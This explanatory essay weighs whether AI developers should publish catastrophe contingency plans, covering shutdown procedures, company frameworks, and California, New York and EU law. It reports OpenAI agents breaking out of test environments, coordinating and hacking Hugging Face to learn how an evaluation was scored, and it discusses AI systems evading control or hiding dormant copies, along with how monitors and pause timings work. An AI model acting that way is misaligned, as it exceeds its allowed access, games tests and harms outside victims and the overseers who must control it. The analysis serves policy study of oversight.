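# Should AI developers publish their catastrophe contingency plans or keep them secret?

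## What an AI catastrophe plan contains

An AI catastrophe contingency plan sets out in advance what a developer will do if one of its models has caused a disaster or is about to. It specifies which observations oblige staff to act, who decides, what they switch off, whom they notify, and when work may start again. People who agree that AI developers need such plans may disagree about who should read them. Some think developers should publish their plans, and others think they should keep them secret. A third group favours divided disclosure, in which developers publish part of a plan and give the rest only to named readers such as a regulator, an auditor or other developers.

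Whether to publish a plan has no simple answer because the same page can be useful to very different people. For example, one page might describe how a company would withdraw its model from service. A hospital whose staff rely on the model could use that page to prepare a backup, and its managers would worry less after seeing it. A regulator could later hold the company to it. A thief with the company's passwords could work out from it how much time was left before the company withdrew the model.

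Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Most of the planning Curi describes concerns Congress and public anger, so the article is weak evidence of how ready the companies are to stop a model.

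That readiness matters a good deal. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If the company did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to seek a court order. Even a court order might not stop the system, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

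### Plans and safety frameworks

A contingency plan differs from a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its most capable models. (California law calls it a "frontier AI framework".) The core of a framework is a set of if-then promises. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time if a model proves able to help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found shared elements including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, limits on deployment and conditions for halting deployment.

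A safety framework sets out measures to prevent a disaster, which usually take effect when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. A contingency plan covers what to do once those measures have failed, so it takes effect in response to an event, such as an alarm.

The two documents do overlap. Some frameworks include a stop. Under OpenAI's, the company halts further development at the level it calls "Critical" until safeguards catch up. Some also touch on incidents, though a framework can promise a contingency plan without including it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy of the time half marks for its escalation procedures, which cover when to pass a decision to someone with more authority or respond more strongly as an incident worsens. Anthropic had promised to develop and rehearse procedures for pausing training and for handling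 security breaches involving model weights and severe jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). But it gave few of the actual steps and did not mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early statement of the idea. It covers what a developer should do when testing has failed to catch a dangerous model, or when people find ways to make a released model dangerous. It uses a four-part cycle from cybersecurity (preparation, monitoring, execution, follow-up) and sets out a range of restrictions that a developer could impose on a model already in use. At the time, there was very little public work on what happens after release.

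### The emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tests the US government's readiness against three scenarios that a developer could also use for its own plan. The first is the theft of model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with this file and enough computers can run the model. The second is catastrophic misuse, and the paper's example is users who get around a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The third is loss of control.

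A developer can do more about some of these events than others. When a customer misuses a model on the company's own servers, the company can close the account or withdraw the model, though it cannot recall a pathogen design that is already circulating. It has even less control over a stolen model. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models whose access the developer controls, because nobody can enforce access restrictions on openly released ones, and much the same is true of a stolen copy. A plan for theft therefore consists largely of detecting it early and warning the right people.

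Loss of control is the hardest to define. It means that a developer can no longer reliably direct, restrict or stop an AI system, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses nearly the same test. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it would cover a chatbot that gets past one guardrail, which is too minor a failure to justify shutting down a data centre.

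Several researchers have graded loss of control. The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, plots twelve scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt, then sorts them into three bands. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The plot uses economic impact as a stand-in for both scales, and Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are not exact.

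*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses mainly on whether people can regain control. It starts from the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is impossible, a response plan cannot help, and the useful work happens years earlier, when people build infrastructure that an AI system could not take over. If it is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system, neutralise it and recover.

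Gruetzemacher then divides loss of control into two kinds that call for opposite styles of response. In an accidental loss of control, systems interact too fast or depend on one another too tightly, much as in a stock market crash. The remedy is an automatic circuit breaker that is ready in advance and easy to reset. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For this kind, Gruetzemacher wants deliberate steps of increasing severity, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

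The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures are limited to a single data centre. Class 1 restricts infrastructure such as networks and whole cloud regions. Class 2 shuts down power and production on a scale that would probably disrupt food, water and medical supply for billions of people. Class 0 includes incidents that a developer can easily stop without help, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that begins at "extremely costly". A developer can carry out Class 0 measures itself but has to call a government for anything beyond them, so its plan should say when it will make that call.

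As of mid-2025 that "when" was missing. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, found gaps at every stage:

- In detection, governments and developers had no shared view of which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. They relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may act differently in a test from how it acts in use.
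- In escalation, developers' frameworks took no consistent approach, and there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.
- In containment, ordinary cybersecurity tools might not suffice, and any measure might fail if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

They recommended that developers write well-defined escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

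The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since offered a scale of warning levels up to Level 5, at which control mechanisms have fundamentally broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents from summer 2026 involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use. Such a scale could supply the thresholds that RAND found missing, but only if developers tie actions to the levels.

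### An example plan

Aldermoor is an invented company that sells access to one large model over the internet. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also takes the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, but it deals with prevention. Aldermoor's contingency plan has eight entries, most of which follow O'Brien and colleagues. The times and job titles are made up.

| Entry | Aldermoor's version |
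|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Weights leave the company's network; the model gives real help with a mass-casualty weapon; or the model keeps acting after an instruction to stop. Staff do not wait for proof of harm. |
| 2. Decision-maker and deputies | The head of security decides. After ten minutes without an answer, the decision passes to a deputy, and after twenty to the senior engineer on shift. |
| 3. Graded actions | Close accounts; limit what the model can do and how fast; serve only essential customers; shut the model down completely. |
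| 4. Notification | The regulator and the cloud provider within an hour, other developers within a day, the public as soon as customers lose service. |
| 5. Cover for customers | Hospitals and emergency services switch to an older model or to manual working, and practise the switch twice a year. |
| 6. Technical means and locations | The systems that carry out each action, and the sites that house them. |
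| 7. Contacts and credentials | Private telephone numbers, and the passwords and keys that responders need. |
| 8. Conditions for restarting | Engineers have found and fixed the cause, outside testers agree, and the board approves. |

If the first entry is badly worded, the developer may never get to the other seven. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through a set of escalation rules and compared the results with current law. They found that most legal triggers require confirmed harm. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", its term for certain serious events involving a frontier model, but a leak of weights counts as one only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Aldermoor acts on the theft itself, because a developer can detect the theft but usually cannot see what happens to the weights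 on somebody else's computers.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff stop treating alarms as emergencies after too many false ones. OpenAI has dealt with part of this problem by making a pause the default. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an automated monitor pages staff when an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

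The deputies in the second entry matter when a crisis starts at night. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers. By five the security team has concluded that it was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further authorisation. Without that page of the playbook, the team leader might well have waited for one of them to wake up. Some industries give even more people the power to stop work. On Toyota's production line, for example, any worker can pull a cord that halts production.

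For the third entry, O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction that developers can combine: limits on who may use the model, how often, with which features, for which purposes, and whether it runs at all. Intermediate options matter because a company that can only do nothing or switch everything off will hesitate to do either. Full shutdown is also more complicated than the phrase "kill switch" implies. Scribner points out that a powerful AI system runs across many machines, so it can't be shut down at a single point.

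Shutdown also hurts customers, who need time to prepare. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to have their own plan in case a model becomes unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer and its safety-critical customers agree in advance to fall back on an earlier model, ordinary software, or people, and write this into their contracts. In another of their scenarios, the company considers keeping those customers connected while everyone else loses access, but decides against it because attackers could break into any of the exempted accounts and carry on from there.

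To carry out the plan in an emergency, Aldermoor's staff need the complete technical entry and credentials. Both go out of date quickly as people change jobs and engineers replace equipment.

The last entry gets less attention than shutdown and may be harder to get right. Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat only postpones it, and that an adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices to activate at that point. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" before a developer re-releases a model capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outside auditors involved in the testing. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing customers a minimum uptime give the company a financial reason to restart too soon, and suggest adding an exception for emergencies.

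### The possible readers

Eight kinds of reader might want Aldermoor's plan. For the **public**, including journalists and voters, publication could make the plan a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be visible and damaging to Aldermoor. A **regulator** could read the plan without publication if Aldermoor made a confidential filing, which the regulator may review but not publish. Aldermoor could also publish a version with redactions, removing some passages from the public copy but keeping them in the full one. An **auditor** would want to read the full text and watch a drill.

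**Rival developers** have a practical interest because a flaw in one company's model may well exist in theirs. O'Brien and colleagues encourage developers to share triggers and response tools through industry bodies, as far as security, trade secrets and competition law allow. **Customers** mostly need the fifth entry and some idea of the third. **Staff** need to know which decisions are theirs, but they don't need every password.

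Attackers would look in the plan for the delays, the exempted accounts and the locations. Some attackers may be insiders, and O'Brien and colleagues count insider threats among the weaknesses a developer should plan for. An attacker could therefore read even a plan that is never shared outside the company.

Developers train AI models on public text, so a plan published online could end up in the training data of the system it is meant to stop. It is unclear whether that would be bad. Gruetzemacher expects credible, strong containment measures to have a "deterrence effect" because an AI system calculating whether it could usurp human control would face more uncertainty. That argument is theoretical, and it applies only to a system that makes such calculations. The system would also need to know that the measures exist, but not where they are or how they work.

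## What AI developers have disclosed

No leading AI developer is known to have published a complete contingency plan. Outsiders have to use safety frameworks, blog posts and incident reports to work out what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would do in an emergency. OpenAI has confirmed that it has a written plan and has described it in outline.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mentions an "AI Safety Incident Response Plan" and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI publishes neither. The framework describes how the company handles incidents in about 350 words. Staff may hear of a possible incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They follow the plan to decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which "appropriate internal teams" to tell. Response teams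 then investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents".

OpenAI does not list those actions, give the severity levels, or name the person who decides. Its framework uses the phrase "shut down" only when explaining what loss of control means, not when describing what OpenAI staff might do to a model.

OpenAI wrote the framework largely to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the EU's code of practice, the framework is the public summary of a longer document. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, with its reasons. It makes no such promise about the response plan, which it could rewrite without outsiders noticing. OpenAI also does not say whether any regulator or auditor has read the plan or whether staff have rehearsed it.

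OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, discloses much more about one kind of emergency. It sets out the 30-minute rule for pausing agents that Scribner reported. When the monitoring system "identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary", it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams "are expected to pause the activity", which is softer than "must pause". OpenAI does not list the boundaries it regards as critical or explain who decides if the three teams disagree.

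The rule mainly covers training and testing inside the company, so it would not help a hospital work out when its staff might lose access to a model they use.

OpenAI published a broader account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, covering research, use inside the company and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reported that training halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research systems stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

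The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In August OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those figures still hold and nothing triggers the automatic halt, an agent could carry on for about an hour before anyone stopped it, though staff might well act sooner. Journalists can work this out only because OpenAI published the figures, which also lets attackers work it out.

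Set against Aldermoor's eight entries, the framework and the August statement cover the following:

| Entry | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Partly. A likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off the highest alert, but OpenAI gives no list of boundaries or severity levels. |
| 2. Decision-maker and deputies | Partly. OpenAI names three teams, but no person, job title or deputy. |
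| 3. Graded actions | Partly. Staff pause the activity. OpenAI gives no sequence of milder and stronger steps. |
| 4. Notification | Partly. OpenAI reports to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" and considers whether to contact anyone else. |
| 5. Cover for customers | Nothing. |
| 6. Technical means and locations | General descriptions of monitoring and isolation, with no locations. |
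| 7. Contacts and credentials | Nothing. |
| 8. Conditions for restarting | An account of one set of pauses, but no standing rule. |

A company has good reason to keep its emergency passwords secret, but the gap in the fifth entry is harder to explain, because customers can't prepare for an interruption without some idea of what the developer would leave running.

OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face breach in July, it paused the use of its frontier models in research systems for work that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed that work case by case to decide what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped one form of training on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold in August while staff tested safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not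 specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so outsiders cannot tell what the company would have to do before restarting next time.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its older policy on capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI treats this framework and its newer one as companions.

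### The other developers

According to METR, AI companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. These frameworks mostly concern prevention, and each has only a few sentences on what happens in an emergency.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework provides for a "response plan" when a model reaches an alert threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability shown in tests. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework as saying that the plan "will be reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies", and gives Google's examples of those bodies, which are two safety councils and a compliance council. A committee can reasonably take its time over a test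 result, but not over a theft in progress. The passage covers part of Aldermoor's second entry, since it identifies who approves a response but not who would act at one in the morning.

According to the same comparison, Anthropic's high-risk cases go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. That again covers part of the second entry. Anthropic's 2025 promise of pause and breach procedures relates to the first and third entries but doesn't give the steps. Anthropic has since changed its policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

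xAI was unusually direct about shutdown in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. The company listed steps it might take if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, including loss of control. It would notify law enforcement and cut off the accounts involved. If leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, it would temporarily shut the system down completely. This short passage covers parts of the first, third and fourth entries, and a member of the public can understand it.

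In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if its risk reached the "critical" level. The promise depends on an assessment of what the model could do, so it is a preventive measure. It does not cover what Meta would do about a released model that was already causing harm.

### What outside scores can measure

Several organisations grade developers on safety, but their grades can be a poor guide to which company has published the clearest emergency steps. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks companies across six domains. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for relatively strong transparency. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, even though it had published a plain paragraph about shutdown.

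The previous winter's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was more critical of the industry as a whole. It found that none of the companies had convincingly shown how it would prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. For the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D for existential safety, the domain that covers these risks. These findings concern prevention, however, and a company could do poorly on them while having a workable but unpublished response plan.

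At least one company says it has an emergency response plan for AI safety incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), a table of evidence behind the grades, includes the company's survey reply, which describes a plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Those features match Aldermoor's first two entries better than anything in OpenAI's public framework does. The table also contains the entry "No public control plan found".

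Outsiders can learn from a survey reply like this that a plan exists and roughly what is in it, but not whether the threshold is sensible or whether the commander has the authority to shut down a profitable product. They also have to rely on the company's own account. Still, the reply put little burden on the company and revealed no obvious weakness, so it is hard to see why its competitors could not publish as much.

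The 2025 scoring exercise that gave Anthropic half marks for escalation covered risk management more broadly. Its assessors scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapting principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Emergency response has no heading of its own, although some criteria, such as the one on escalation, bear on it. A company could therefore raise its score considerably by describing its tests better, without saying more about what it would do after a disaster.

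All these exercises depend heavily on what companies choose to publish or report. A low score may mean that a company has no plan, or that it has a good one and keeps it secret. Outsiders can't tell which until there is an incident.

### What the Hugging Face breach revealed

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI had published its governance framework about two months earlier, so outsiders can compare the framework with what happened.

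Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to supply detailed evidence, in a technical postmortem released by 29 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already said that its models had no malicious intent and had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Hugging Face's evidence supported that account. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the postmortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

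In early August, the breach and others involving Anthropic's models became a political matter. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. Representative Greg Casar asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings. Meanwhile, the White House privately briefed companies on a new framework under which they could submit models for government review before release. Officials did not plan to publish the details.

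Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued on 8 August, in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, that the public knew of the hacking failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an AI governance organisation, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Their claim is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case, because the victim published its own evidence. It is much more convincing for an incident that never leaves a developer's network and has no victim to report it.

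OpenAI's account changed over these weeks. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. It later said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate, and that Astra, a more capable model then in development, had played no part. Dubach does not consider these changes a failure of public reporting, because a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and when. That seems right, since an investigation that never revised its first account would be more suspicious. But as of 16 August, Dubach had found neither OpenAI's promised technical report nor any findings from the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab.

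OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports on the attack on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered these reports and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive appeared to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

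OpenAI's report was frank about the company's failings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" that models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. The public learned of it only because OpenAI disclosed it, at least four weeks after Hugging Face's postmortem.

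The published framework had given outsiders little idea of what to expect. OpenAI applied its risk procedures to released models but only "in some cases" to models used internally, and the breach came from an internal test of an unreleased model. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far more than this breach is known to have caused. Its definition of loss of control gives murder, assault, extortion and theft as examples of criminal conduct by an AI system. Hacking is not listed, but a model that evaded its developer's controls would meet another part of the definition.

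Some of what OpenAI had published was reassuring. In the framework, it said that it ran models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. In August it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the safeguards in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Outsiders could not have known beforehand that research systems lacked some of the protection that customers' systems had.

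Hugging Face might also have wanted to know how quickly OpenAI would warn a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. The framework contains no promise to warn such a company. At most, it commits OpenAI to consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". The notification entry in Aldermoor's invented plan also omits the victim, listing only the regulator, the cloud provider, other developers and the public.

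OpenAI's response plan may have told staff to act on the warning signs, and staff may have failed to do so. Alternatively, the plan may have had no trigger that covered those signs, or may have left unclear whether an agent hacking its way out of a test was an AI safety incident or a cybersecurity one. The first failure calls for training and discipline, while the others call for a better plan. OpenAI has since said that it is "centralizing and strengthening its incident response process", which suggests that responsibility had been scattered. Nobody outside the company can check whether this is the right fix without seeing the plan as it stood in May.

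## What the law makes public

Neither California nor the European Union required OpenAI to publish the response plan its staff had in July. Lawmakers there and in New York have concentrated on safety frameworks, and have developers send some other information to officials in confidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this kind of law. A developer can comply fully with all of these laws without telling the public what it would do in an emergency.

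### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (section 22757.12(a)(8)).

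A company can describe its approach to incidents without giving its triggers, naming the person who decides or listing what staff would switch off. If Aldermoor earned enough to fall under the law, it could probably comply by writing that it monitors its models, grades incidents by severity and refers serious ones to senior staff, who take appropriate action. OpenAI's text on the subject is longer, at 350 words, but similar in kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill became law, noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

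A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. This duty to comply gives the framework some force, but it also gives the company a reason to be vague. If Aldermoor published its rule that a decision passes to a deputy after ten minutes, and the deputy got the call after fifteen, Aldermoor might have broken the law. It would be much harder to prove that a rival had broken its framework if it had promised only to "escalate as appropriate."

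**Redactions.** Under subdivision (f), a developer may redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Aldermoor could therefore publish its graded actions, black out the time limits, and explain that it had done so for security, which would at least let readers know that time limits existed.

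However, a developer only needs to redact details that it has put in the framework. If Aldermoor keeps its time limits in a separate internal document, it has no redaction to explain. Leaving details out is easier than redacting them and attracts less attention. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to routinely send the unredacted framework to the state, so officials may have read no more of it than the public has.

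**Misleading statements.** Subdivision (e) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they comply with their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban isn't limited to the framework, so it should also cover announcements such as OpenAI's August statement on pausing agents. A company would take a legal risk by claiming to have held emergency drills when it hadn't, but not by holding no drills and never mentioning them.

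**Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer need not report how its staff responded or whether they followed a plan.

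The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. For reporting purposes, theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. (A separate definition, used for whistleblower protection, also counts property damage from stolen weights.) Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

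Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No deaths or injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face breach, so this is the only category it could easily fit. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or got past its controls without deception.

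The public will see very little of these reports. They are exempt from requests under the California Public Records Act. Legislators justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Officials may still pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report, with the incidents anonymised and combined. So few companies fall under the law that the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to conceal which one had an incident.

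**Internal use.** Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need may read them.

An earlier draft would have made the assessments public. Legislators changed this to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

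The Hugging Face breach ten months later began in the kind of internal use that legislators had taken out of public view. Public assessments would have let outsiders ask about the safeguards on research systems, even if they had not exposed the weakness beforehand.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to California's law.

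The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the amended text. It has the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's law, the same ten matters for the framework and the same grounds for redaction. But California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" those matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), wrongly treats the two requirements as identical in wording.

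The difference could matter for incident response. A detailed account of how a company handles incidents ought to include who takes charge and what they can do, and OpenAI's current framework includes neither. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country would have to meet New York's standard. But nobody has tested the wording in court, and a developer could redact the details on security grounds, though it would have to disclose that it had done so.

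New York's reporting deadline is also tighter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. As in California, incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The first anonymised annual report is due in 2028.

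Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a section protecting employees of frontier developers. That makes it harder to find out whether a company follows an unpublished plan, because its staff may be the only people who know.

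Large developers must register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and give it three contacts for official inquiries. The office publishes a list of registered companies but leaves out the contacts. These contacts are a small part of Aldermoor's seventh entry, and most people would agree that the regulator should keep them private.

The new office could eventually ask for much more. It may consider extra "reporting or publication requirements", and the bill's examples include "sharing plans and protocols" and sending frameworks to the office. "Sharing plans" could mean that developers share their plans, or it could mean plans for how they share information. If the office adopted the first reading and a court agreed, New York could require developers to file or even publish contingency plans without passing another law. This is the closest either state's law comes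 to requiring the plan itself.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for AI developers, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers "systemic risk" from the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the code must give the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. They must also send a report on each model, normally by the time they release the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. European officials therefore see text that California officials may never receive. But the framework need contain only a "high-level description" of how the company manages risk, so Aldermoor's could omit its triggers and time limits. The AI Office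 can ask for more, because signatories must keep track of their "processes, measures, and key decisions" and provide this information on request. That probably covers a contingency plan, though the code never mentions one by name.

The code goes further than California on who takes charge. Signatories must define who manages the response to serious incidents and describe how they have assigned responsibility for risk. They can give this job to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product. These executives know the systems well, but they may also have the most to lose from a shutdown. The code partly addresses this by having another executive, who doesn't run those activities, monitor how the company manages risk.

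Incident reporting is much broader than in the American states. A signatory must send its initial report within:

- two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

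These periods start when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Theft of weights is reportable even if no one has been hurt. The code also covers development before release, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would seem to fall under the five-day rule.

In its initial report, the company must say what it has done or intends to do about the incident and what it recommends that the authorities do. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. An official could compare these reports with the framework to see whether the company had done what it promised, which would not be possible with California's four-part report.

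The public gets far less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. Unlike California's law, the code does not require them to say what kind of material they removed or why. A developer covered by both must still meet California's standard, so Europeans may learn more from its California disclosures than from its EU ones.

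The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give a large developer a much stronger reason to answer the AI Office's questions than a $1 million penalty would. But they do not require the AI Office to publish the answers, which it must handle under the Act's confidentiality rules.

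### The AI Kill Switch Act

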